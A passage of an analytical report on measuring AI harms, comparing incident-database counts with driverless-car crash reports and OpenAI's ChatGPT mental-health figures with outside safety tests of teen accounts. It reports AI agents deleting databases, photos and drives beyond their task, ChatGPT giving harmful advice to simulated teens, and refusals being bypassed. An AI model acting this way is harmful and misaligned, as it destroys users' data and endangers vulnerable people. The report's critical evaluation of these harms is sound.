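Finally, they divided AIID incidents by the miles driven, which they could do only for December 2020 to November 2024. The number of incidents was roughly flat over those four years. There were 39 incidents in 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million miles, and the rate fell by an average of 0.023 per million miles each month. Over 48 months, that adds up to a fall of about 1.1 per million miles. This would be a big improvement, but the monthly rates varied so much that it may not be real. The p-value was 0.274, which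 means that if the true rate had not changed, a trend at least this steep would still appear about 27% of the time. Researchers usually want that figure below 5%.

Abraham and colleagues take the falling rate as a sign that the incidents result from more driving rather than more danger. The data fit that explanation, but they also fit an unchanged rate per mile.

### Problems with the test

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the two sources cover different incidents. The state's reports come from companies testing driverless cars in California. The AIID incidents come from several places and include Teslas whose drivers were supposed to be supervising the car. One incident involves the navigation app Waze during a wildfire, and another is an allegation that Tesla misrepresented its software, which has no obvious connection to the number of collisions in California. Abraham and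 colleagues left out the Teslas when they later read the reports themselves, but they describe no such step for the statistical comparison. The per-mile rate has a similar flaw, since it divides incidents from several places by miles driven in California alone.

The match is also poor because the AIID had so few incidents, about 0.8 a month during the years with mileage figures. Even if journalists had picked collisions to write about at random, chance alone would have left more than four months in ten with no incident. A series this sparse can't track changes from month to month, so the weak correlation doesn't prove that journalists choose unrepresentative cases.

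Months with no recorded incidents also lower the agreement on phases. The AIID had none in 46 of the 85 months. The rules label such months "no evidenced occurrence", a label the state's reports never received, so the phases could not match in those months. In the other 39 months, the phases matched 13 times, against about eight expected by chance. This is a higher rate of agreement than across all 85 months, but the AIID's phase was still wrong in two-thirds of the months when it had incidents.

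The paper also gives the period from January 2019 to February 2025 as 85 months, when it is 74. If the researchers used 85 months starting in January 2019, the last 11 would fall after the AIID data ended, and counting those months as empty would have made the AIID look worse than it was. But even if all 13 matches fell within the 74 months, agreement would rise only to 17.6%.

A more serious weakness is that the phase label can depend on a technical setting, just as the one for deepfakes depended on a judgement. In the AIID series, 26 of the 128 months switch between "endemic mitigated" and "endemic unmitigated" depending on where the researchers set one threshold. These seem to be the months with exactly one incident. The threshold stated in the paper would make them "unmitigated", but the paper's table of results lists them as "mitigated".

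The paper also contradicts itself about the trend in AIID incidents. One analysis of the full 128 months finds no significant change, while another finds a significant rise of about 44% every 37 months. A later passage comparing driverless cars with deepfakes mentions a steep fall.

These problems make 0.123 and 0.062 imprecise measures of how good the AIID is. A test limited to driverless collisions in California might well give higher figures. But Cruise's suspension doesn't show up in the AIID, whatever the exact figures are, and the database would need many more incidents a month before anyone could use it to follow a trend.

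Abraham and colleagues also tried the kind of expert reading they want panels to do. From the AIID's reports, they identified Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its exit in 2023 as the moments when the risk changed. This is a sensible use of the reports but a weak test, because they also had the state's figures and knew what they were looking for. They also assumed that companies avoid making their cars more dangerous, so that changes in the number of incidents come mostly from changes in miles driven. That assumption may be reasonable, but it rules out using the method to tell whether a fix made the cars safer or less safe per mile.

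### What incident records are good for

Incident records can show a minimum amount of harm. The California figures suggest how far this minimum may be below the true number. Even if all 75 AIID incidents were collisions in California, they would be less than a tenth of the 793 that companies reported to the state. Nobody knows the equivalent fraction for chatbots or scams. The minimum is also only as reliable as the recorded cases, and many AIID titles include "allegedly" or "reportedly" because no court or investigator has confirmed what happened.

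The records are better at revealing new kinds of harm. Between February and April 2026, Atherton noticed a growing number of incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's computer or accounts, damaged what they were working on. One agent reportedly deleted a website's database and its backups. Another allegedly deleted 15 years of family photos while organising someone's desktop, and a third reportedly wiped an entire drive when it was supposed to clear only some temporary files. The editors put seven incidents in this group. That is far too few to estimate how often agents delete things, but even one such incident can show a developer that an agent should ask before it deletes a folder.

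The details in an incident report can be more useful than the number of incidents. Waymo's cars reportedly drove past stopped school buses at least 19 times, which led to a federal investigation. The AIID records this as a single incident, so it adds no more to a yearly total than the incident with the cat. But the entry shows that the same fault recurred in a particular situation, which is enough for an engineer to start looking for the cause and for a regulator to ask whether the company has fixed it.

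The records are least useful for judging whether a particular company's products are getting safer. More than a third of incidents since 2023 involve AI from an unknown developer, according to Booth. When a scam spreads on Facebook, Atherton explained, the reports name Facebook's owner, Meta, but not the tool the scammers used. TechRound reported that Cybernews found ChatGPT named in 35 incidents in 2025 and Grok, Claude and Gemini in 11 each, but that most incidents named no tool. If a company halved the scams people commit with its voice-cloning software, its total in the AIID might not change, because nobody had traced the scams to that software.

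## Do developers' figures agree with outside tests?

A company can find out how its chatbot treats people in distress by examining the replies. OpenAI's figures on ChatGPT are mostly compatible with the failures that outside testers report. But OpenAI and the testers disagree about alerts to parents, and two of the outside groups seem to disagree with each other about whether ChatGPT gives teenagers dangerous advice.

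### The October 2025 update

OpenAI evaluated its October 3, 2025 update in three ways. It estimated how often ChatGPT gave undesired responses in real conversations with users. It asked psychiatrists and psychologists to review more than 1,800 replies that the new model and older ones gave to difficult messages. It also ran automated tests, each with more than 1,000 difficult conversations, in which a language model graded the replies.

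| Type of conversation | Undesired responses in production traffic, compared with August's GPT‑5 | Undesired responses in clinicians' ratings, compared with GPT‑4o | Acceptable replies in automated tests, August's GPT‑5 → October's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | −65% | −39% (677 replies) | 27% → 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | −65% | −52% (630 replies) | 77% → 91% |
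| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | about −80% | −42% (507 replies) | 50% → 97% |

The automated tests count acceptable replies, while the other two methods count bad ones. In the automated tests, acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92%, so unacceptable ones fell from 73% to 8%, a reduction of 89%. For psychosis and mania, bad replies therefore fell by 89%, 65% or 39%, depending on the method.

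Part of the gap comes from comparing against different older models. If GPT‑4o gave 100 undesired responses to a set of messages, a 39% reduction would leave 61. If those 61 were also a 65% reduction from August's GPT‑5, that model would have given about 174. On the same conversations, the two figures would be consistent only if August's GPT‑5 was much worse than GPT‑4o, which is roughly what CCDH said about GPT‑5 that October. OpenAI's figures can't confirm this, since they come from different sets of conversations. The 65% measures improvement over August's GPT‑5, not over GPT‑4o.

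The choice of test conversations also affects the results. In the technical addendum it published the same day, OpenAI says it built the new automated tests around cases its existing models were not yet handling well. Older models will score badly on such tests, which leaves a newer one a lot of room to improve. The gains were smaller on two self-harm tests in the addendum that already existed when August's GPT‑5 came out. Failures fell from 12.6% to 6.7% on one and from 19.5% to 11% on the other, a little under half in each case. However, OpenAI had been working on self-harm for longer, so there may have been less left to fix.

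The clinicians' ratings are probably the most informative of these results because they draw on clinical experience. They still aren't an outside test, because OpenAI recruited the clinicians and some members of the same network wrote ideal replies for the company. The clinicians also reached the same verdict on a reply only 71% to 77% of the time. If they approved of about half the replies, they would agree about half the time by chance, and Cohen's kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. An automated score of 97% therefore shows that replies follow OpenAI's written standard, not that any given clinician would approve of 97% of them.

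OpenAI gave no starting level for either production traffic or the clinicians' ratings. A 65% reduction could be from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, which would leave very different amounts of harm. The production figure also depends on finding the relevant conversations. OpenAI warns that because these are so rare, small differences in how it measures them can have a large effect on the results.

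### Risk that builds up over time

OpenAI had acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, but it reported that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in its October 2025 test of such conversations. Common Sense Media assessed ChatGPT after OpenAI introduced parental controls. It agreed that ChatGPT had become better at detecting a crisis but found it less safe in extended conversations. Both could be right, even about the same version, because a model whose reliability falls from 99% to 95% during a conversation has become less safe.

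By February 2026, OpenAI was simulating extended conversations about mental health to look for such failures. In May, it reported the results of training ChatGPT to notice warning signs that emerge gradually. Within a single long conversation, safe replies rose by 50% in cases of suicide or self-harm and by 16% in cases of harm to others. In tests that ran over several conversations, where the safety summaries are used, safe replies from GPT‑5.5 Instant, then the default model, rose by 39% in cases of suicide or self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

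These are increases in good replies, so they can't be compared directly with October's reductions in bad ones. OpenAI didn't report the starting rates. If safe replies rose by half, they could have gone from 60% to 90%, leaving one in ten unsafe, or from 40% to 60%, leaving four in ten unsafe. OpenAI also wrote the test conversations to imitate high-risk situations, so the results don't show how often ChatGPT misses a warning sign in ordinary use.

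OpenAI also evaluated the safety summaries more than 4,000 times. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, which suggests that some contained mistakes. In May the summaries covered only self-harm and harm to others, so they could still miss other kinds of crisis. *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the Youth AI Safety Institute's full report of the Common Sense Media test described earlier, gives an example from that August. A tester posing as a 13-year-old told ChatGPT about three days without sleep, hearing voices and receiving secret messages, then wrote that it was a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, although it also recommended speaking to an adult.

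### Dangerous advice to teenagers

The harshest figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which recently changed its name to the Center for Countering Digital Harm, according to BetaKit's *Why an international advocacy group is bringing its fight* (2026). For its first large test, in 2025, the group invented three 13-year-olds, one each for self-harm and suicide, eating disorders, and alcohol and drugs. CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* reports that researchers wrote 20 prompts for each child and used them in conversations with ChatGPT that lasted up to two hours. They then ran each set of prompts 20 times through the API, the interface through which other software uses the model. They judged 53% of the 1,200 API replies harmful, and nearly half of the harmful ones also suggested ways to continue.

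The Associated Press reviewed more than three hours of the conversations, in a story carried by PBS. ChatGPT typically warned against the risky activity but then gave detailed, personalised plans for drug use, restricted diets or self-injury. Such a reply could be counted as safe or unsafe, depending on whether one gives more weight to the warning or the plan. OpenAI said its work was ongoing.

In November 2026 the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) reported that 41% of ChatGPT's replies to simulated children were harmful, and 82% when researchers used simple ways of getting round its refusals, according to Newsroom America. The 41% isn't directly comparable with the 53% CCDH found fifteen months earlier, because the tests differed. CCDH's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* notes that the 2025 test used GPT‑4o. Most of that test went through an interface without teen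 accounts, while the 2026 test was of the safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens. CCDH's *Fake friend* (2025) also describes researchers looking for ways round refusals during their conversations. If some of those workarounds carried over into the large 2025 test, its 53% should be compared with a figure somewhere between the later 41% and 82%, and it's impossible to say whether ChatGPT got better or worse.

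The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) reached very different conclusions about dangerous advice from ChatGPT. The institute's testers sent more than 4,000 prompts between July and September 2026, mostly from teen accounts. The institute wrote that ChatGPT did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, and did not generally provide methods of self-harm or plans for restricting food. CCDH reports that ChatGPT recommended ways to self-harm and wrote a goodbye letter for a simulated 13-year-old.

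Exceptions 41% of the time would be a lot for a claim about what "generally" happens. The institute also tested disguised requests. One of its simulated teenagers kept asking about self-harm, first under the pretext of a school project and then as a cooking question. The results may differ because OpenAI changed ChatGPT between September and November, because CCDH chose prompts that were harder to refuse, or because the groups classify similar replies differently. The best way to find out would be for each group to grade the replies the other collected.

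### Crisis referrals before and after the teen version

The institute's main criticism was that ChatGPT often failed to refer teenagers to someone who could help. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of the institute's 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource. Testers sent the same prompts from 13-year-olds' accounts both before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on August 18, 2026.

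| What the reply contained | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A specific kind of medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| A general medical resource | 46% | 37% |
| At least one of the above | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent wording, such as "right now" or "call 911" | 88% | 78% |

The share of replies with at least one resource fell by three percentage points, or about six replies out of 201. Chance could easily produce a drop that small, since ChatGPT may answer the same prompt differently on another day. About 20 fewer replies named a hotline, which is less likely to be due to chance. Most of that drop came from a few subjects. The share of replies naming a hotline fell from 63% before the launch to 3% afterwards for depression, and from 88% to 77% for suicide and self-harm,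 but it rose from 4% to 58% for substance use. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in 27 of 30 replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), where the experts thought none was necessary.

Clinical reviewers thought much of the advice after the launch was sound, and in some areas better than before. ChatGPT refused to give one simulated 13-year-old a minimum calorie target, recognised her fainting and fluttering heartbeat as signs of danger, and repeatedly told her to tell her mother and see a paediatrician. But only 13% of replies to crisis prompts contained a question, down from nearly all before the launch, when the question was often whether the user was in immediate danger. Replies were also about half as long but harder to read, at roughly a tenth-grade level instead of an eighth-grade one.

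The new version may not have caused these changes. The institute acknowledges that OpenAI could have altered the underlying model between the two rounds, and it didn't check how closely its graders agreed with one another. It is also unclear whether the responses got worse overall. ChatGPT named fewer hotlines but told more teenagers to turn to adults they trusted, which might suit many of them. That advice would be less help to someone like the institute's simulated 14-year-old, who lived with an abusive father and felt that nobody was there for her.

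### Parental alerts and age estimates

Both outside groups found that OpenAI's alerts to parents rarely arrived. The institute created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's, and had testers play four teenagers in crises involving suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour. Testers made the danger explicit within the first few exchanges, but no alert arrived.

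Two accounts that the institute had used for weeks did produce alerts, two each. On the account it tested before the launch, one alert arrived three hours after the first message about a crisis and the other three days after. On the account it tested after the launch, both arrived within an hour of testing on the subject. The institute inferred that alerts depend on a history of worrying conversations, not on how serious a message is.

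OpenAI gave the institute a simpler explanation, which is that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. It has since added this to its help pages. The delay could explain why the new accounts produced no alerts while the older ones did. But Tom Siegel, the institute's executive director, replied that some of the new accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alert (Maxwell, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens’ Safety Guardrails Fail to Flag Crises or Limit Engagement*). The institute doesn't say how many. Alerts about eating disorders did not start until September 10, so any earlier conversations on that subject could not have triggered one.

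The evidence for the theory about accumulated history is therefore four alerts and an unknown number of valid failures. A better test would be to leave the accounts linked for a day, hold one explicit conversation on each, and wait. Still, parents who link an account because they are already worried would not expect to wait three hours for protection, and until recently OpenAI's help pages didn't mention the wait. The institute adds that some teen mental health apps called a parent within 15 minutes of a similar disclosure.

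Alerts also don't help a teenager whom ChatGPT treats as an adult. The institute registered several accounts with an age of 19 and sent about 1,000 prompts from them over seven days, on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT never moved these accounts to the teen version, even when testers said they were 13 and its replies acknowledged this. This shows that stating an age in a conversation isn't enough to trigger the change, but it is weaker evidence about how many real teenagers the system misses. OpenAI also estimates age from how and when people use an account and how old the account is, and a tester can only partly imitate a teenager's habits.

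### Other companies' chatbots

Common Sense Media worked with Stanford Medicine's Brainstorm Lab on *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), which covered ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta AI. They found that the chatbots had recently become better at handling explicit talk of suicide and self-harm, but that all four consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions that affect young people. This is partly good news for the developers, because an outside group found improvement where the danger was most obvious.

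According to Education Week (2025), Meta objected that the test took place before it introduced important updates for teenagers. A second company said the assessment overlooked safeguards such as local crisis hotlines, break reminders and alerts to parents. Companies change their products so often that Meta's objection is hard to avoid, but later updates don't make the findings wrong about the version people were using during the test.

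Products also differ widely. The Media Ecosystem Observatory's *Online Harms AI Audit* (2026), a Canadian study, used multi-step attacks to draw harmful content from several companies' systems. The rate of harmful replies ranged from under 2% on the most resistant system for developers to about two-thirds on the most permissive consumer product. In a test by CCDH and the news channel CNN, eight of ten chatbots helped users posing as teenagers to plan violence, according to the International Business Times UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* (2026). Neither study was about users in distress, but the gaps between products are a reason not to apply ChatGPT's results to its competitors.

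### Why the results differ so much

Outside testers mostly choose messages that call for a careful reply, because a random sample of teenagers' conversations would be largely about other things. CCDH's 41% is therefore the failure rate on its own prompts, and multiplying it by the number of teenagers using ChatGPT wouldn't show how many receive harmful replies. If one in 10,000 of teenagers' messages were like these, and ChatGPT failed on 41% of them, it would give about four harmful replies per 100,000 messages. OpenAI's automated tests have the same limitation, and the company warns that their error rates don't represent average use.

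Simulated users can make a product look either worse or better than it is. A researcher looking for failures will keep trying after a refusal, when a real teenager might give up. But a teenager might also hint at a problem instead of stating it, which gives the chatbot less to react to. New accounts also have no history, so they are a fair stand-in for someone's first week with ChatGPT, but perhaps not for someone who has talked to it every day for a year.

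Results also depend on whether testers use the app or the API. ChatGPT for Teens consists of settings, instructions, classifiers and interface features that OpenAI adds for certain accounts. A test through the API leaves most of these out, so it measures the model more than what a teenager would see. The Canadian audit compared both kinds of system, but if the systems at its two extremes also come from different companies, they can't show how much the interface matters. An app can also introduce problems. During one simulated psychotic crisis, ChatGPT interrupted to ask which of two replies the tester preferred, although someone who has not slept for four days is a poor judge of which reply is better for them. OpenAI collected this kind of feedback from users before the sycophantic update of April 2025.

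Test results also depend on conversation length, because some safeguards appear only after many messages. In nearly 2,000 prompts sent to ChatGPT for Teens, the institute saw two reminders to take a break, both in conversations of more than 150 messages. Testers who sent almost 400 prompts in three hours but kept starting new chats saw none. A test with short conversations would miss both this safeguard and any failures that take an hour to develop.

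Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how each group defines a bad reply. OpenAI counts replies that break its own written standard, and CCDH counts replies that it considers harmful. The institute also counts what is missing from a reply, and expects ChatGPT to offer a crisis resource in at least 95% of the cases where its experts want one. For example, a reply might refuse to help a girl lose weight quickly and tell her to talk to her mother. It would probably pass a test for harmful content because it contains nothing dangerous, but the institute would count it as a missed referral if its psychiatrists had decided that her message called for a hotline or a doctor.

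### Which claims conflict

OpenAI's 65% reduction and CCDH's 41% may both be correct, because they come from different conversations, under different definitions, more than a year apart. They can't both describe the same test, since a failure rate that fell by 65% to reach 41% would have started at 117%. OpenAI's score of 92% on mental health and the institute's finding that ChatGPT named a hotline in only 32% of replies about psychosis may also both be correct. OpenAI was checking whether replies did anything its policies forbid, such as affirming a delusion, and a reply can pass that check without naming a hotline.

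The outside tests also don't refute OpenAI's claim that the October 2025 update helped, because none of them compared August's GPT‑5 with October's on the same prompts. The institute compared two much later versions in 2026, with mixed results. It says OpenAI has published no safety data on individual features of the teen version, so there are no developer figures to check against the institute's own.

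OpenAI and the institute directly disagree about the alerts. OpenAI says the testers didn't wait long enough, and the institute says some did. Both sides have a stake in the answer, since OpenAI is defending a product and Common Sense Media had already rated ChatGPT a high risk in 2025. But two of Common Sense Media's experts welcomed separate versions for minors on the day OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, and asked for evidence that the safeguards worked (Torney and Radesky, *What We Still Need to Know About the New ChatGPT for Teens*). Possible bias on either side doesn't show who is right about the alerts. OpenAI could supply some evidence by publishing how many it sends and how long they take to arrive.

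## Is harm falling in total, or only per use?

Mengesha and colleagues estimate that between 2024 and 2025, the share of chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm in the United States that went badly fell by almost half, but the number that went badly rose by two-thirds. Both estimates depend heavily on OpenAI's own figures, and the rise becomes a fall if one compares different months.

### How the researchers built the estimate

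Their method starts from a question with four parts. The subject is conversations between US users and chatbots. The opportunity for harm arises when a user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and the risk event is the chatbot encouraging those thoughts or failing to discourage them. The timeframe is a calendar year. So "harm" here means that the chatbot responded in one of these ways, whether or not anyone was injured.

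The researchers also rank the evidence in tiers. The first tier is a direct count from an authoritative source, such as crash reports that companies must file. If no direct count exists, they use the second tier, which combines partial sources. If those sources are insufficient, they ask experts for a plausible range. They give no estimate if the experts can't agree or if the top of the range is more than 100 times the bottom. The self-harm estimate is in the second tier because nobody publishes the number of such conversations.

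Incident databases could provide only a minimum count of harms. After removing duplicates and general articles from the OECD's monitor, the researchers found one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but the researchers' software counted at least 10,014 harms in those 12. Nearly all of those harms came from two entries, one of which was OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts.

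The main estimate has three steps:

1. **Users.** The researchers took ChatGPT's weekly users, assumed that about 18% were in the US, and scaled up to include other chatbots. This gave 34 million weekly US users in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.
2. **Conversations.** OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied this percentage to every month and every company.
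3. **Bad conversations.** From OpenAI's test results, they assumed that 60% of these conversations went badly until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | ×3 |
| Conversations that went badly | 2.4 million | 4 million | ×1.7 |
| Bad conversations as a share of the total | 0.60 | 0.33 | −44% |

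### What "mitigating" means

Mengesha and colleagues sort each type of harm into one of four trajectories, according to whether exposure and the harm rate are rising or falling.

| | Harm rate falling | Harm rate rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding | Concentrating |

If the evidence can't establish both directions, the harm is "unclassifiable". Chatbot conversations about self-harm are classified as "mitigating", but the label doesn't depend on total harm. The researchers warn that a "mitigating" harm may be growing or shrinking in total.

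They also give the labels weights of 58.6% for mitigating, 31.6% for unclassifiable and 9.8% for escalating. To get these, they assumed that the harm figures were probably right to within a factor of two and the exposure figures to within a factor of 1.5. They then drew many random sets of values within those margins and classified each set. On these assumptions, about 82% of the draws would show a falling harm rate and 14% a rising one. They then shifted more of the weight to "unclassifiable" to account for doubt about the direction, so the 58.6% is lower than the chance that the rate fell. The same margins imply a chance of about 85% that total harm rose, a figure that the researchers don't give.

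However, the margins don't account for how the two totals are related. The researchers calculated bad conversations by multiplying all conversations by an assumed bad share, so dividing bad conversations by all conversations just gives back that share, averaged over the year. The fall from 0.60 to 0.33 is therefore OpenAI's test results weighted by the amount of use, and adds no new evidence that chatbots became safer. The random draws also treat errors in the two totals as unrelated, but a mistake in the number of conversations would change both by the same factor and leave the harm rate unchanged. The rate is uncertain mainly because the assumed shares of 60%, 20% and 8% may be wrong.

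### The answer changes with the period

The yearly totals also don't show a sharp turn in the middle of 2025. The weekly figures, which are not in the paper, come from multiplying the same inputs for single weeks. For the months between the researchers' published endpoints, the table assumes about 70 million US users in January 2025, based on ChatGPT's 300 million users worldwide, and steady growth after that. Adding up the months with these assumptions reproduces the paper's yearly totals.

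| | Weekly US users | Conversations about suicide or self-harm per week | Assumed bad share | Bad conversations per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | 34 million | 51,000 | 60% | 30,600 |
| July 2025 | 164 million | 246,000 | 60% | 148,000 |
| August 2025 | 180 million | 270,000 | 20% | 54,000 |
| October 2025 | 212 million | 318,000 | 8% | 25,400 |
| December 2025 | 243 million | 364,500 | 8% | 29,200 |

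On these figures, bad conversations rose almost fivefold by July 2025, then fell by more than 80% in three months. In December there were slightly fewer per week than in January 2024, even though there were seven times as many users. Almost 80% of the bad conversations in 2025 happened before August.

Total harm therefore rose by two-thirds from 2024 to 2025, but fell by about half between the last three months of each year, from roughly 750,000 bad conversations to 350,000. Both comparisons would get the label "mitigating". Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier can't detect a spike and reversal within a period.

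The last two rows show that between fixes, the weekly number rose by 15% from October to December because more people were using chatbots, even though the bad share stayed at 8%. If growth continues, it eventually cancels out a one-off improvement, so total harm stays down only if the fixes keep coming or use levels off.

### How much the inputs can bear

These totals are unreliable because the shares of bad replies come from OpenAI's deliberately difficult tests, not from ordinary use. If the true shares were a tenth as high, there would have been 240,000 bad conversations in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025, rather than millions. The totals may also include replies that fell short of OpenAI's policy in some other way, without encouraging suicide or failing to discourage it.

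The trend would still hold if the tests exaggerated failures equally for every model, but OpenAI's other figures make this doubtful. The assumed drop from 20% to 8% in October 2025 has some support, since it is a fall of 60% and OpenAI estimated a 65% fall in real traffic. The assumed drop from 60% to 20% in August has much less. Together, the two assumed drops amount to a fall of 87%, but clinicians who compared GPT‑4o with October's GPT‑5 found only 52% fewer undesired replies about self-harm. As the earlier comparison of OpenAI's figures suggested, August's GPT‑5 may even have been worse than GPT‑4o.

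This matters because the assumed fall in the harm rate is only just large enough to bring the weekly total in December 2025 below its January 2024 level. With 7.1 times as many users, the rate had to fall by more than 86%. Using the clinicians' 52% instead would give about 105,000 bad conversations a week in December 2025, more than three times as many as in January 2024. The clinicians worked with difficult conversations, though, so their figure may not apply to ordinary use either. The starting point is also uncertain because OpenAI published no comparable results for models older than GPT‑4o.

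Keeping the share constant at 0.15% for two years is another guess. OpenAI produced that figure near the end of the period and warned that its estimates of how common such conversations are might "change materially". If the true share in 2024 was 0.25%, there would have been 4 million bad conversations that year, the same as in 2025. If it was 0.10%, there would have been two and a half times as many in 2025 as in 2024.

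Applying OpenAI's figures to every company probably makes the industry look safer than it is. OpenAI's share of use fell from around 80% to around 60% over the two years, so a growing share of the people covered by this assumption were using other companies' products. If OpenAI's rivals made no progress and 60% of their conversations about self-harm still went badly in December 2025, the weekly total would again be about 105,000. Character.AI, whose chatbots play invented personalities, grew from 28 million monthly users to 45 million. Such products are popular with teenagers, and their designers want them to agree with users. An average based on ChatGPT could fall even if the teenagers using these products saw no improvement.

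There is fairly strong evidence that use grew several times over and moderate evidence that ChatGPT's replies improved in late 2025, but no reliable figure for how many conversations went badly in any given week. The yearly total probably rose in 2025, because most of the year had passed before the improvements came. The total at the end of 2025 may have been higher or lower than two years earlier, depending on which of OpenAI's figures one uses.

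### Scams are harder to count

The method works less well when people cause harm on purpose. Mengesha and colleagues also tried to classify investment scams that use deepfakes. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and reported losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI. But victims often don't know whether a video was fake, and most never complain to anyone.

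Exposure is even harder to estimate, because scammers don't report how many people they try to cheat. The researchers suspect that attempts are growing faster than losses, which would mean that each attempt succeeds less often. But they label the harm "unclassifiable" because they can't quantify the attempts. A lower success rate also might not reduce total harm, since sending another thousand fake videos costs a scammer almost nothing.

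### Do population figures show an effect?

US suicides barely changed as chatbot use tripled. If bad conversations were causing a large number of suicides, the total might have risen noticeably. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) gives 48,824 suicides in 2024 and a provisional 48,789 in 2025. With later records included, 2025 instead shows a rise of nearly 250, according to *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026) by KFF, a health research organisation. Totals of this size would typically differ by about 300 by chance, even if the underlying risk were the same in both years. KFF also reports that firearm suicides reached a record while suicides by other means continued to fall, a pattern that chatbots would not obviously produce.

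These figures make a very large effect unlikely but can't rule out a smaller one. There were an estimated 1.6 million more bad conversations in 2025 than in 2024. If one in 1,000 of them led to a suicide, there would have been 1,600 extra deaths, which should have been visible in the figures unless something else lowered the number of suicides. If one in 10,000 did, the 160 extra deaths would have been too few to distinguish from normal variation.

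Emergency departments record suicide attempts that people survive. *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts*, by Singichetti, Cammack and colleagues, analyses visits to 3,184 US facilities from 2021 to 2025. Suspected attempts accounted for 15.3 of every 10,000 visits in 2024 and 15.5 in 2025. Among 12- to 17-year-olds, the rate fell each year from 99.6 in 2021 to 73.3 in 2024, then rose to 78.9 in 2025.

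Most of that rise, which looks worrying given how many teenagers use chatbots, came from a 5% fall in teenagers' visits for all reasons. The average number of suspected attempts in this age group increased by 2%, from 3,225 a month to 3,295. Singichetti and colleagues don't discuss AI. They suggest that prevention campaigns and the end of pandemic disruption may have contributed to the longer decline, and any effect of chatbots would have to be distinguished from influences like these.

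Surveys of young people mostly point towards improvement. *Youth Health in Focus* (2026), from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reports that fewer high school students seriously considered, planned or attempted suicide in 2025 than in 2023. The Jed Foundation's *New Data on Teen and Young Adult Mental Health* uses a federal household survey to describe a similar decline among people aged 12 to 25 from 2021 to 2025.

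For adults, even that one household survey can give two different impressions. Chatterjee (2025), in *Teen suicide is on the decline, new federal data shows*, reports that the percentage of adults with suicidal thoughts or attempts stayed about the same from 2021 to 2024. Suicide Prevention Resource Center's *Suicidal Thoughts and Suicide Attempts* reports that the number of adults with suicidal thoughts rose by 2 million over the same years, to 14.3 million. Both can be true because, in a country the size of the US, a small change in a percentage can amount to millions of people.

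Surveys about AI use come closer to showing whether total harm is falling. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* covers 20,847 people and finds that daily users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression. Using AI may make some people more depressed, but depressed people may also use chatbots more often, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

Another survey asked 3,466 American adolescents directly about harmful replies. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reports that 14.7% said a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, and 13.0% said one had encouraged suicidal thoughts. These shares are much higher than OpenAI's 0.15% would suggest. Even if a different 0.15% of users had the kind of conversation OpenAI counted every week, only 7.8% would have had one in a year, and many of those conversations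 would have gone well. Such conversations may be far more common among teenagers or on other companies' products, and some respondents may have counted replies that a clinician would have considered harmless. Asking the same questions every year would show a trend without relying on any company's data.

### Subtracting the harm that chatbots prevent

All these totals leave out people whom a chatbot helped. Mengesha and colleagues say a full analysis should use net harm, which is the harm AI causes minus the harm it prevents by replacing something worse.

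Net harm is easier to estimate for driverless cars because they can be compared with human drivers. The researchers found that reported driverless-car crashes in the US nearly doubled, from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while miles driven rose from about 57 million to 187 million. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from 9.4 to about 5.4. Net harm is the number of driverless-car crashes minus the number human drivers would have had over the same miles. If human drivers would have had more, driverless cars prevented crashes overall, even though their own total rose. The comparison must cover the same kinds of road and count the same kinds of crash.

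For a chatbot, the comparison is with whatever the user would have done otherwise, which nobody observes. A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that one in 10,000 bad conversations causes a suicide attempt, and one in 10,000 good conversations prevents one. Applied to the researchers' totals, these rates give:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts caused by bad conversations | 240 | 400 |
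| Attempts prevented by good conversations | 160 | 800 |
| Net effect | 80 more attempts | 400 fewer attempts |

Chatbots would have caused more attempts in 2025 than in 2024, but their net effect would have changed from harmful to beneficial. If only one in 40,000 good conversations prevented an attempt, the net effect in 2025 would have been 200 more attempts instead of 400 fewer. Nobody knows how often conversations cause or prevent attempts, so we don't know whether the net effect is harmful or beneficial.

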